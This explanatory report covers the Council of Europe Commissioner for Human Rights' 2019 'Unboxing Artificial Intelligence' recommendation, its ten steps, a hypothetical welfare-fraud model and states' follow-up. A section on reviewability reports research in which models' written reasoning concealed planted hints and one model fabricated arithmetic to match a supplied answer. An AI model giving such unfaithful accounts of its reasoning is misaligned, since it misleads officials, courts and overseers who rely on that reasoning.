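# The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights and the "Unboxing Artificial Intelligence" recommendation

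## What is the Commissioner for Human Rights, and why did the office take up AI?

The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights is an independent, non-judicial office in Strasbourg that advises European governments on human rights. On 14 May 2019, then-Commissioner Dunja Mijatović published "Unboxing Artificial Intelligence: 10 steps to protect human rights" ("the 2019 Recommendation"). It gives national authorities non-binding advice on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems run by public bodies or companies from harming people's rights. It came out a few months before the Council of Europe started preparing an AI treaty and two years before the European Union proposed its AI Act.

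Ten states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 47 members in 2019 and has had 46 since it excluded Russia in 2022. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it, alongside others such as Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Member governments make its decisions through the Committee of Ministers, and national parliamentarians sit in its Parliamentary Assembly. Its best-known institution, the European Court of Human Rights, hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights and issues judgments that bind the state concerned. The Commissioner is separate from the Court and has none of its powers.

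### What the Commissioner may and may not do

Finland pushed for the office, heads of state and government backed it at a summit in October 1997, and the Committee of Ministers adopted Resolution (99) 50, which sets out the Commissioner's mandate, on 7 May 1999 (Council of Europe, 1999). Article 3 lists nine tasks. The four most relevant to AI are advising on how to protect human rights and prevent violations, supporting national ombudsmen, identifying shortcomings in the law and practice of member states, and reporting on a specific matter whenever the Commissioner thinks it appropriate. Article 8 adds that the Commissioner may issue "recommendations, opinions and reports". Mijatović, as Commissioner, therefore did not need permission to take up AI.

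Under the same resolution, the Commissioner may help a state fix a shortcoming only with that state's agreement, and may not take up individual complaints. Someone who loses a disability benefit because of a faulty algorithm can write to the office, but cannot get a ruling from it. According to the Council of Europe's page on the office, the Commissioner may still use reliable information about individual cases to draw conclusions and start wider initiatives. While the terms of reference were being drafted, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) proposed letting the Commissioner deal with individual cases as an exception, if they were not already before the Court, but the governments left that out.

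The Commissioner works mostly through visits, letters and publications. On a country visit, the Commissioner meets ministers, judges, ombudsmen and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and tours places such as prisons, psychiatric hospitals and asylum centres. A report or letter with recommendations may follow, which the office publishes online with the government's reply, as the Council of Europe's *Annual Activity Report 2019* (2020) describes. The office also addresses problems that many states share, through longer issue papers, opinions, and short articles under the heading "Human Rights Comment".

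The Commissioner can also intervene before the Court as a third party, which means submitting written observations or speaking at a hearing without being on either side. This power comes from Article 36(3) of the Convention, not from the 1999 resolution. Mijatović first used it in person in September 2018, in a case about Spain's summary returns of migrants from Melilla to Morocco (Council of Europe, 2019). She argued that such returns deprive people of any assessment of their situation, but in February 2020 the Court's Grand Chamber found that Spain had not violated the Convention.

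Governments do not have to agree with the Commissioner. The Council of Europe's *2nd Quarterly Activity Report 2019* (2019), which covers the weeks in which the AI text came out, records three cases in which parliaments passed measures Mijatović had criticised. On 15 May she published a letter asking Serbia to reconsider a bill on life imprisonment without conditional release, and the Serbian parliament adopted it six days later. On 23 May she published a letter objecting to parts of a German bill on removing people obliged to leave the country, and the German parliament passed it on 7 June with those parts intact. The Polish parliament also passed sentencing rules she had criticised in a letter, though the president then sent them to the Constitutional Tribunal for review. It is unclear whether her letter influenced that decision.

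### Election and holders

Member states nominate candidates, the Committee of Ministers draws up a list of three, and the Parliamentary Assembly elects one for a single six-year term. Before the vote, a committee of the Assembly interviews and ranks the three candidates. The Assembly can depart from this ranking, and in 2018 it elected Mijatović although the committee had ranked her second, according to the CGLJ's *Council of Europe Elects First Female Commissioner for Human Rights*. A candidate needs an absolute majority to win in the first round. If nobody gets one, the candidate with the most votes in the second round wins.

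Both recent elections for Commissioner went to a second round. Mijatović won hers with 107 votes, against 103 for Pierre-Yves Le Borgn' of France and 19 for Goran Klemenčič of Slovenia (PACE, *Dunja Mijatović elected Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights*). If three of her voters had chosen Le Borgn' instead, he would have won, and perhaps brought other priorities to the office. Her successor, Michael O'Flaherty, won by a wider margin, with 104 votes to 70 and 37 (Council of Europe, 2024).

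| Commissioner | Country | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Álvaro Gil-Robles | Spain | 1999–2006 |
| Thomas Hammarberg | Sweden | 2006–2012 |
| Nils Muižnieks | Latvia | 2012–2018 |
| Dunja Mijatović | Bosnia and Herzegovina | 2018–2024 |
| Michael O'Flaherty | Ireland | from 2024 |

### The standing of a Commissioner's recommendation

The Committee of Ministers also issues recommendations, and these carry more formal weight than the Commissioner's. When the Committee adopts one, as it did on human rights and business in 2016, it speaks for the governments of the member states. The Council of Europe's Statute allows it to ask each government what it has done in response. A Commissioner's recommendation is the advice of one office-holder, and no government votes on it. Under Resolution (99) 50, the Commissioner's information-gathering must not become a general reporting system for states.

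Neither kind is legally binding, so a government that ignores one of the ten steps breaks the law only if a treaty or statute already required the same thing. But much of what Mijatović asked for in 2019 rests on duties that states already had under the European Convention and data protection treaties. An advantage of not needing a vote is that the Commissioner can publish without first negotiating the wording with 47 governments.

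### How the office came to AI

The office had worked on digital rights before Mijatović arrived. In December 2014 Muižnieks released an issue paper, the Council of Europe's *The rule of law on the Internet*, which paired an outside author's analysis with recommendations from the Commissioner. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed it in *Ground-breaking paper on internet rule of law launched by Council of Europe* (2014) and picked out four topics, none of them AI: law enforcement by private companies, mass retention of data, police access to data across borders, and surveillance by security agencies. The underlying argument would carry over to AI, though. As Muižnieks wrote in the Council of Europe's *Do not switch human rights off*, standards that apply offline must also apply online.

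Mijatović's background was in media regulation. She helped found Bosnia and Herzegovina's communications regulator and was its director of broadcasting. From March 2010 she was Representative on Freedom of the Media at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a separate intergovernmental body. The OSCE biography *Dunja Mijatović* lists new media and digitalisation among her fields. In April 2018 she became the first woman to hold the Commissioner's post. Agence Europe's *Dunja Mijatovic begins term as human rights commissioner of Council of Europe* (2018) reports that she named implementation as her single priority when she took office, meaning getting states to apply the norms and treaties they already had.

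Three months later she published a Human Rights Comment on AI, *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*, dated 3 July 2018. She took up the subject because AI "touches on many aspects of my mandate". Although she was a former media-freedom official, she discussed privacy and discrimination before free speech. Apps and social media platforms, she wrote, collect data on people's health, politics and family life and use it to profile them. Systems that learn from biased data produce biased results and make them look objective. As an example, she cited research showing that Google displayed adverts for highly paid jobs more often to men than to women. On free speech, she wrote that Facebook and YouTube were filtering extremist videos by criteria they had not made public. She also wrote that facial recognition could help the police find a suspect but could also let a government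 watch everybody.

Much of the later programme is already in that comment:

- States should make sure that the companies which design and run AI systems uphold human rights standards.
- Decisions that rely on algorithms should be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge them.
- States should invest in "AI literacy", so that citizens understand what these systems do to their lives.
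- National human rights structures, meaning ombudsman offices, equality bodies and national human rights institutions, should be equipped to deal with discrimination by AI.

She also promised to focus on AI during her mandate. The comment sets out no procedures. It does not discuss assessing a system's effect on rights before using it, or who should supervise the people who use it.

Over the next months AI came up in the office's other work. Mijatović had visited Estonia in June 2018 and discussed AI with the prime minister, and her report on the visit urged careful thought about using AI in care for older people. The Estonian Human Rights Centre's *Commissioner’s recommendations deserve consideration* (2018) highlighted this point for the authorities. In October her staff took a training course on business and human rights that touched on AI, and in December they discussed its risks with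 human rights defenders in Helsinki. That month Mijatović also discussed AI, among other things, with Michael O'Flaherty, the director of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

The Finnish government, which then chaired the Committee of Ministers, and the Council of Europe held a conference on AI in Helsinki on 26 and 27 February 2019. In her speech, the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* (2019), Mijatović announced that a document to help member states would follow "in the coming months". She opened by saying that a person harmed by a state official can take the state to court but cannot sue an algorithm. This slightly oversimplifies the problem, because a person can sue the authority or company that relied on the algorithm, and the hard part is finding out what the algorithm did.

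The Commissioner cited two cases, from Estonia and France. In Estonia, a reform had introduced automatic re-evaluation of people's incapacity for work. NGOs told her that some people with disabilities had lost their benefits because of incomplete health data and a lack of face-to-face interviews. In France, applicants to higher education had complained that Parcoursup, the national admissions platform introduced in 2018, discriminated against pupils from certain high schools. The French ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, responded in January 2019 by calling for more transparency and pointing to criteria that might discriminate, such as place of residence and school of origin. Neither case proves a violation, since the Estonian account was second-hand and the Defender of Rights described only potential discrimination. But both concern public bodies in member states, where the Commissioner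 has some leverage.

The speech also supplied some of the missing procedure. States should push companies to assess the human rights impact of their systems, and should strengthen independent oversight. For the groundwork Mijatović pointed to three Council of Europe texts, all less than three months old:

- The European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems (December 2018) set out principles for courts, including non-discrimination, transparency and control by the user.
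- The Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection (January 2019) applied data protection principles to AI, with separate advice for policymakers and for developers.
- The Committee of Ministers' Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes (February 2019) warned about systems that use personal data to predict and steer what people think and choose.

An earlier Council of Europe study, *Algorithms and Human Rights*, had examined how automated data processing affects a series of individual rights, and Mijatović had drawn on it in her July comment. The three newer texts dealt separately with courts, personal data and manipulation. National authorities did not yet have practical advice from the Council of Europe that covered all of these together.

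She kept raising the subject that spring. On 4 March, at a meeting of European national human rights institutions in Geneva, she said she intended to emphasize AI, and several institutions replied that they wanted to work on it too, according to the Council of Europe's *1st Quarterly Activity Report 2019* (2019). On 16 April she spoke on a panel about government regulation of AI at Stanford University and asked for better knowledge of existing international standards and closer adherence to them. This applied her April 2018 priority to a new technology. It also suits the office, because a Commissioner's mandate is to promote human rights as the Council of Europe's existing instruments define them, and a Commissioner can call for new law but cannot make it.

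The Council of Europe's *Ethnic profiling* (2019), a Human Rights Comment published on 9 May, discussed police stops and checks based on race or origin. In it, Mijatović wrote that machine-learning algorithms in "predictive policing", which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, were in some cases perpetuating such profiling. She asked states to regulate these algorithms and to invest in AI literacy.

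Five days later she published the 2019 Recommendation. In the text she thanks two outside experts, Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully of the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases on digital rights in Europe. The press release, *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2019), lists ten areas of action, from impact assessment to AI literacy, and mentions a checklist to help authorities act on them. Mijatović addressed the text to member states, but she also planned to use it as a "toolkit" in her own talks with governments, national human rights structures and what she called AI actors, the people and companies that create, own, make, manage or supply these systems.

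## What do the ten steps require?

The 2019 Recommendation has a short introduction, ten numbered steps, definitions, and an annexed checklist that turns the steps into do's and don'ts for officials. Mijatović used both "should" and "must", but the Recommendation is not binding on governments.

The Commissioner noted that there was no agreed definition of AI and supplied a working one, close to the wording of the OECD AI Principles published the following week. Her definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that makes recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. The system takes in data from people or machines and produces its output using a model built by hand or learned by software.

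This definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot and a formula that adds up ten weighted facts about a benefit claimant, so an authority can't avoid the ten steps by calling its system "statistics". But it also covers spam filters and route planners, and there is no list of exempt low-risk systems.

The definitions also divide a system's lifecycle into four phases: design (including data collection and model building), testing, deployment, and operation. These phases determine when an authority has to repeat some of its checks.

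### Step 1: human rights impact assessments

When the Council of Europe announced the recommendation, Mijatović pointed out that public authorities increasingly use AI to evaluate people's personality or skills and to allocate resources. Under step 1, each state should pass a law requiring its public authorities to carry out a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) of every AI system they buy, develop or use.

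In a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), the authority first assesses the system, and then an independent oversight body or an outside researcher or auditor reviews it. Both must examine the algorithm, how officials choose its inputs and interpret its outputs, and whether the system stays under meaningful human control. This matters because a high fraud score does little harm if a caseworker treats it as a reason to phone someone, but a lot if the caseworker stops the person's payments.

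The authority must do its first HRIA before it acquires or develops the system. It must also assess systems it already has, and repeat the assessment at regular intervals, at least at each new phase of the lifecycle. It must publish the results, including the outside reviewer's findings. Step 1 goes further here than EU law, which already required data protection impact assessments in 2019 but does not require authorities to publish them.

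What happens next depends on the findings:

- If the system poses a "real risk" of violating human rights, the HRIA must set out measures to prevent or reduce that risk.
- If the system is already in use, the authority must suspend it until those measures are in place.
- If no measure can meaningfully reduce the risk, no public authority may use the system.
- If a violation has already happened, the authority must remedy it and act to prevent another.

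An authority should also not buy a system from a company that refuses to waive confidentiality or trade secrets where these obstruct the human rights impact assessment or its publication.

Mijatović later tightened several of these rules in the Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (2023), her review of what states had done since 2019 ("the 2023 Follow-up"). She extended the rule about uncooperative suppliers to cover using a system as well as buying it. She also wanted HRIAs to consider all human rights, since many looked only at privacy or discrimination. They should also apply the tests that human rights courts use, which would give assessors a method that the 2019 text mostly lacked. Under these tests, an assessor checks whether a law permits the interference with someone's rights, whether the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim, and whether it is proportionate to that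 aim.

### Steps 2 to 10

**Step 2 is public consultation.** Authorities should consult the public at least twice, when they procure a system and when they carry out the human rights impact assessment. They should invite companies, academics, NGOs, the media and the groups the system will affect, and publish enough information beforehand for people to understand what the system does.

**Step 3 covers the private sector.** States should implement the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the Committee of Ministers' 2016 recommendation on the same subject. The main tool is human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for harm its business may cause, tries to prevent it, and reports on what it did. States should ensure that AI actors do this "where appropriate".

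**Step 4, information and transparency.** The public should be able to find out when an AI system plays a part in decisions that significantly affect people's rights, and to understand how those decisions are made and checked. An authority that relies solely or significantly on a system's output to decide about a person must promptly tell that person. In public services such as welfare and healthcare, anyone who deals with an AI system must be able to reach a human professional without delay. One of the strictest rules in the text is that no AI system should be so complex that humans cannot review and scrutinise it.

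Under **Step 5 (independent oversight)**, states should create, by law, independent oversight of AI in the public and private sectors, using existing bodies, new ones or both. These bodies should investigate on their own initiative, handle complaints, and intervene when they find a risk of human rights violations. Authorities and companies must give them the information they need. In the 2023 Follow-up, Mijatović specified that this includes datasets and source code, and that oversight bodies need the power to suspend a system. She also warned against leaving oversight to data protection authorities, which rarely have the mandate or expertise to deal with other rights.

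**Step 6, non-discrimination.** States must not use AI systems that discriminate, and must protect people from companies' systems that do. They should pay special attention to groups at higher risk, including women, children, older people, people with disabilities, and ethnic and religious minorities. The strictest rules apply to predictive policing systems, which an independent auditor must test before deployment. If the audit finds signs that a system profiles particular groups, the police cannot use it.

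**Step 7** covers data protection and privacy. Anyone who builds, trains or uses an AI system with personal data needs a legal basis for processing that data, and the processing must be proportionate to its purpose. Sensitive data, such as data on genetics or ethnicity, requires extra safeguards. States should implement the modernised version of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty.

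**Step 8** covers expression, assembly and work. States should monitor how automated content moderation affects free speech and people's ability to organise, and how much power over information a few technology companies hold. They should strictly regulate facial recognition, with legislation that sets clear limits on its use. They should also track how many jobs AI creates and destroys, and retrain workers who lose theirs.

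**Step 9** covers remedies and contains three more of the strictest rules. AI systems must always remain under human control, even if they make individual decisions without human intervention. Responsibility for a human rights violation must always lie with a natural or legal person (a human being or an organisation such as a company or a ministry). People who say an AI system violated their rights should not face a higher burden of proof than other claimants. States must also give them an effective remedy and access to relevant evidence held by the other side. Anyone significantly affected by an automated decision should at least be able to have a human intervene and consider their views before it takes effect.

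**Step 10, AI literacy.** Governments should teach officials, judges, police officers, oversight bodies and the general public about AI, including in schools. The teaching should cover how AI can help or harm people's rights, as well as how it works.

### An example: a city buys a fraud-scoring model

A hypothetical city pays housing benefit to 20,000 households and wants to buy a model that scores each household's fraud risk. The vendor says the model is 95% accurate and that its input variables and weights are a trade secret.

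The city has to begin its HRIA before it signs anything. Suppose 400 of the households are committing fraud, and in a trial the model flags 1,000 households, of which 240 are fraudulent and 760 innocent. The vendor's figure is correct, since the model is right about 19,080 of the 20,000 households. But about three in four flagged households are innocent, and a model that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. In the 2023 Follow-up, Mijatović asked authorities to publish the expected number of false positives and false negatives, which would be much more useful to the public than the accuracy figure. Under step 2, the city should publish such information before it consults claimants, tenants' groups and others on the purchase.

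The next requirement, external review, depends on what data the reviewer gets. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other predicting healthcare coverage. The auditor only had to compare a model's results between groups, which is about as simple as audits get. Even so, common ways of trimming and anonymising individual records could make the estimates much less reliable.

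Sample size alone can determine whether an audit detects a disparity. Say the city has 1,600 households from one ethnic minority, and the model flags 10% of them, against 5% of all households. If the vendor shares a sample with only 40 of those households and the model flagged four, the 95% confidence interval for the group's rate runs from about 4% to 23%. That range includes 5%, so the auditor can't rule out that the model flags the group at the same rate as all households. With all 1,600 records, the interval is about 9% to 12%, and the disparity is clear.

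Step 6 now applies. A disparity does not by itself prove discrimination, but the city must find out what causes it, which requires knowing the model's input variables. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an algorithm examined at Austria's public employment service that sorted unemployed people into three tiers using inputs that included gender and care obligations. If our city's model relies on something like postcode, removing it may close the gap. If nothing closes the gap and the city cannot justify it, the city must not use the model.

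The vendor might offer to fill in a standard disclosure form instead of giving the city access to the model. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied one such form, which US local governments use to ask AI vendors 23 open-ended questions. They analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that governments needed, partly because vendors saw the form as marketing and worried about legal risk and competitors. Those disclosures were voluntary and often public, so a vendor might tell a paying customer more in private. But the city could not complete an HRIA with the form alone.

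If the vendor keeps refusing, the city should not buy the model. A compromise is possible, though, because step 1 requires the city to publish the human rights impact assessment, which need not include the source code. The vendor could show everything to the reviewer and let the city publish the findings. The city has more leverage if it can find another vendor or do without a model.

Suppose the city fixes the problems and deploys the model. Under step 4, the city must tell claimants that it uses the model, and notify anyone whose benefits it cuts largely because of a score. Under step 5, an oversight body can demand the data, take complaints and intervene. Under step 9, a claimant can ask for a human to review her case before the city stops her payments. If she sues, she should get access to information on how the model produced her score and how the caseworker used it.

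Courts have decided real cases similar to both parts of this example. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague overturned the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for spotting possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. The same year, a court in Bologna found that a food-delivery company's algorithm indirectly discriminated against riders. According to the 2023 Follow-up, the Bologna judges complained that they could not examine the algorithm more closely because the company had not disclosed its operating rules. The riders' side still won, but a claimant with a less obvious case might lose without that information.

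### Gaps in the wording

The biggest gap in the requirements is between public and private users. If a bank bought the same model to screen loan applicants, step 1 would not oblige it to do an HRIA. The bank would only have to carry out due diligence "where appropriate", and Mijatović did not say when that is. Step 5 puts private companies under independent oversight and step 6 protects their customers from discrimination, but these safeguards mostly work after the system is in use.

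"Real risk" has no threshold either. The European Court of Human Rights uses the same phrase when it decides whether a state may deport someone who could face torture, and decades of judgments have given it a meaning there. No comparable case law existed for algorithms in 2019. It is therefore unclear whether there is a real risk if the city wrongly investigates 760 families, or only if it wrongly stops their benefits. The authority that wants the system judges this first. An outside reviewer can disagree in public, but step 1 does not give the reviewer a veto.

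"Meaningful" human control is similarly vague. A caseworker could spend two minutes on each of the 1,000 flagged households and still formally make every decision. Most people would not call this meaningful, but the text does not rule it out. A minimum time per case, or a check on how often caseworkers overrule the model, would have been easier to enforce.

Mijatović's position on facial recognition was less restrictive than the one the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights later took. Digital Watch's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights calls for moratorium on AI systems* reports that the High Commissioner wanted a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until authorities could show that it met privacy standards and had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. The two positions may be closer in practice, because a police force that followed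 step 1 would have to assess its cameras before buying them and suspend their use if it found a real risk. But a moratorium keeps the cameras off everywhere until the authorities have met those conditions, whereas step 8 lets a parliament authorise them.

The rule that claimants should face no higher burden of proof than usual also helps them less than it seems to, because they must still meet the usual burden in a dispute where the other side holds most of the evidence. In the 2023 Follow-up, Mijatović went further and called for new AI laws to reverse the burden of proof in discrimination complaints, a practice she described as an existing human rights safeguard. The user of the algorithm would then have to show that it did not discriminate.

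### What would the reviewability rule exclude today?

The rule that no system may be too complex for human review is hard to apply to large language models (LLMs), which hardly anyone in government was using in 2019. A fraud score that adds up weighted facts easily meets the rule if the vendor reveals the weights. If the city instead gives each claimant's file to an LLM and asks whether to investigate, the model can write out its reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, and a reviewer can read it. It is unclear whether that counts as review.

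A model's written reasoning explains its answer only if it reflects what drove that answer, and often it doesn't. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. In one type of experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and check whether a model that adopts it says so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model that had been given the answer to a trigonometry problem worked backwards from it and invented arithmetic to match, which would have looked like a normal calculation to a benefits officer reading it.

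The percentages call for some caution because both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues mention a critique arguing that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. They also think written reasoning remains useful for communication and monitoring if people verify it before treating it as an explanation. But the problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives examples of models whose reasoning left out important parts of their decisions, though it does not estimate how often this happens.

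Newer models may be harder to review in this way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The alternative is to look inside the model, where the evidence is more mixed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They wrote short descriptions of what neurons respond to, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Their colleague Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,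 proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Both works come from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Even a good description of every neuron would not explain why the model picked out a particular family.

A tool from Anthropic comes closer to what a reviewer would need. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system trained to translate a model's internal activity into readable text. The text can reveal that the model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context, which would be useful in a discrimination audit. However, the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and a model that has inferred someone's gender may not have used it in its decision.

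Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to fully explain models. Lindsey describes Anthropic's shift towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith and seven colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025.

If "review" means fully explaining why a system reached a decision, the rule would currently keep LLMs out of any decision that affects people's rights. If it means only testing the system from outside, for example by resubmitting a file with the claimant's name changed, the rule would exclude almost nothing. Mijatović's later wording suggests a standard between these two. She wrote in the 2023 Follow-up that people don't all need to understand in detail how AI works, but that the state must ensure that its decisions rest on lawful criteria and are "open to review".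 On that reading, the city could let an LLM summarise files for a caseworker who checks the facts and gives her own reasons for investigating. But it could not cut a family's benefits on the LLM's recommendation alone, because nobody could reliably tell the family, or a court, what the recommendation was based on.

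## Who took up the recommendation, and did states follow it?

The general press mostly ignored the 2019 Recommendation. In the Council of Europe's report on the second quarter of 2019, Mijatović's office counted over 280 news items about her work, but named only two outlets that had covered artificial intelligence, the Italian news agency ANSA and the Italian portal Tiscali. More than 40 outlets, including the BBC, Le Monde and the New York Times, covered her report on Hungary, which was published a week after the AI text. Her June recommendation on rescuing migrants at sea also got wide coverage, so the format doesn't explain the lack of interest in the AI text. Editors probably found governments' treatment of asylum seekers more newsworthy than general advice about software.

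The office's list left out the trade press. Biometric Update's *European Commissioner calls for strict regulation of facial recognition* based its headline on one rule from step 8. The headline could mislead, since "European Commissioner" normally means a member of the European Commission, an EU body.

Lawyers and NGOs read the text more closely. The law firm Reed Smith summarised all ten steps for its clients in *Council Of Europe Publish Recommendations For The Regulation Of AI* (2019). It called the targets ambitious in some respects and noted that they created no obligation, but expected them to inform later regulation. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civic freedoms organisation, welcomed the text two days after it came out. ECNL was not a neutral judge because, according to its *AI systems should respect freedom of assembly and association* (2019), it had taken part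 in the drafting and Mijatović had accepted all its proposals on civic space. The International Ombudsman Institute, a global network, passed on a Council of Europe summary without comment.

Mijatović and her staff promoted the text throughout the rest of 2019, according to the Council of Europe's annual report. In June she spoke at the opening of RightsCon, a large conference on digital rights, in Tunis, and one of her staff presented the Recommendation on a panel about explaining AI decisions. In September she held a workshop in Paris with more than 30 European equality bodies, partly on what they could do about discrimination by algorithms. In October she presented the main principles at a conference of Council of Europe justice ministers, who were probably her most useful audience because many of the ten steps require legislation. At an OSCE security conference in Vienna in November,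 she asked states to monitor AI systems more closely and strengthen independent oversight.

### How it compared with the EU and OECD texts

Governments had two other new documents on AI to consider that spring. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April. Eight days after the 2019 Recommendation, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles.

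| | EU expert group's guidelines | 2019 Recommendation | OECD AI Principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 8 April 2019 | 14 May 2019 | 22 May 2019 |
| Issued by | Appointed experts | One Commissioner | Governments |
| Addressed to | Anyone who develops or uses AI | National authorities | Governments and AI actors |
| Basis | Ethical principles drawn from fundamental rights | Human rights treaties | Shared values, including human rights |
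| Detail | Seven requirements and a checklist for self-assessment | Ten steps, with rules on when to suspend or reject a system | Five principles and five recommendations to governments |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

Mijatović gave public authorities the most precise instructions but had the least political support. Governments had agreed to the OECD text, and it spread quickly. Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* reports that in June 2019 G20 leaders adopted non-binding principles that drew largely on the OECD's work. The EU guidelines were more practical for a company that wanted to check its own product, but enforcement was weak because nobody outside the company had to look at the answers.

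### Why the big surveys leave it out

The best-known survey of AI principles, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), does not include the Recommendation. It covers 84 documents, among them the Council of Europe's charter on AI in courts. But the researchers stopped collecting documents in April 2019, according to Science|Business, before the Recommendation was published, so we cannot infer from its absence how important they thought it was.

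A second survey, *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), reviewed 116 documents for CAHAI, the Council of Europe committee preparing for an AI treaty. It excluded everything issued by intergovernmental organisations, as well as AI ethics documents aimed directly at anyone other than the private sector. The Recommendation was excluded on both grounds, even though the survey was for a Council of Europe committee.

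The Recommendation's absence from AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* is harder to explain. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin NGO, listed well over a hundred documents, some from as late as 2020, and had no rule against intergovernmental texts. It included the OECD Principles and two Council of Europe documents, one on courts and one on data protection, the second of which it filed under "European Union". The inventory relied partly on readers to submit missing guidelines, so the most likely explanation is that nobody submitted this one. That suggests the Recommendation was not well known among people who followed the subject.

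### Human rights law or ethics?

Most of the documents in these surveys are about ethics, whereas Mijatović started from human rights law. The fullest contemporary argument for her approach is by Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*. They call AI ethics an "empty vessel" because a company can fill it with whatever it likes. Human rights law has an agreed list of rights, courts that have interpreted them for decades, a method for resolving conflicts between rights, and institutions that can investigate complaints. Voluntary codes mostly have none of these, and Yeung and colleagues doubt that companies competing to be first in a global market will keep promises nobody enforces.

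Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of the 84 documents they surveyed and fairness in 68, but the issuers disagreed about what these terms required. For some, transparency meant publishing source code, and for others, disclosing how a system used data or what its limitations were. Ienca and Vayena found that nearly half of the 116 documents they surveyed did not explicitly recommend promoting human rights or warn against violating them.

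But human rights law doesn't cover everything people worry about, as both Yeung and colleagues and Mijatović accept. It binds states directly and companies mostly through the laws that states pass, so a government that passes no law leaves a gap. It can also be too vague to guide an engineer's decisions. A participant in Mijatović's 2023 consultation pointed out that reducing a system's risk of gender discrimination may increase its risk of discrimination based on disability or ethnicity. The right to equal treatment forbids both but doesn't specify which error rate to accept.

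I think the case for human rights law is stronger where a state makes decisions about a person, because the duties already exist and a court can enforce them. But legal vocabulary isn't enough, since the EU guidelines also started from fundamental rights and were still voluntary. Yeung and colleagues add a regulator with powers to investigate and punish, which is close to Mijatović's step 5. They would demand less scrutiny of low-risk systems, whereas her step 1 requires a human rights impact assessment of every system a public authority uses.

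### The 2023 review

Four years later, Mijatović examined what states had done. The Council of Europe's 2023 Follow-up drew on desk research and a March 2023 meeting where she heard from 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures. She again thanked Jansen Reventlow and McCully, the two experts who had helped with the 2019 text, for their research. Their involvement gave the review expert knowledge but little independence from the advice it was reviewing. Mijatović gave examples under seven headings rather than scoring or reviewing each of the 46 states, so a country's absence could mean that it had done nothing or that nobody had mentioned it.

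Her verdict was that states had acted on some of the steps, but inconsistently, and that public authorities tended to get involved too late. She identified three obstacles:

- States regulated AI sector by sector and looked at only a few rights, usually privacy and non-discrimination.
- The public and oversight bodies could not get enough information about AI systems, partly because companies invoked trade secrets.
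- Governments reacted to what companies built, and did little to encourage AI that would strengthen human rights.

She found that most schemes for human rights impact assessments were voluntary for companies, and that many referred to ethics instead of legal standards. According to a 2022 Swedish study, government agencies were somewhat aware that their AI systems affected many people and could discriminate, but did not systematically consider discrimination when they analysed risks or introduced the systems.

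Transparency had improved more. Helsinki and Amsterdam launched public registers of their AI systems in September 2020, and Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam followed. Greece passed a law requiring public bodies to register algorithmic decision-making systems and inform the public about them. Registers may have spread first because they take fewer resources than impact assessments and don't require a city to stop using any system.

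States had done worst on public consultation. Ireland, Malta and Spain had consulted people on national strategies, ethical guidelines or a charter of digital rights. But Mijatović found no state that appeared to have consulted the public on buying or deploying a particular AI system, which is what step 2 asks for. In the same chapter she said British procurement guidelines established an "obligation" to hold public consultations. If that obligation existed, it is odd that she could not identify any consultation held under it.

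States also made slow progress with companies. By 2023, 21 of the 46 member states had national action plans on business and human rights, but few explicitly dealt with AI. Luxembourg's did, but seemed to rely on data protection law to handle the risks. Mijatović thought some governments might be waiting for the EU and the Council of Europe to finish their own AI rules, and reminded them that their existing duties applied in the meantime.

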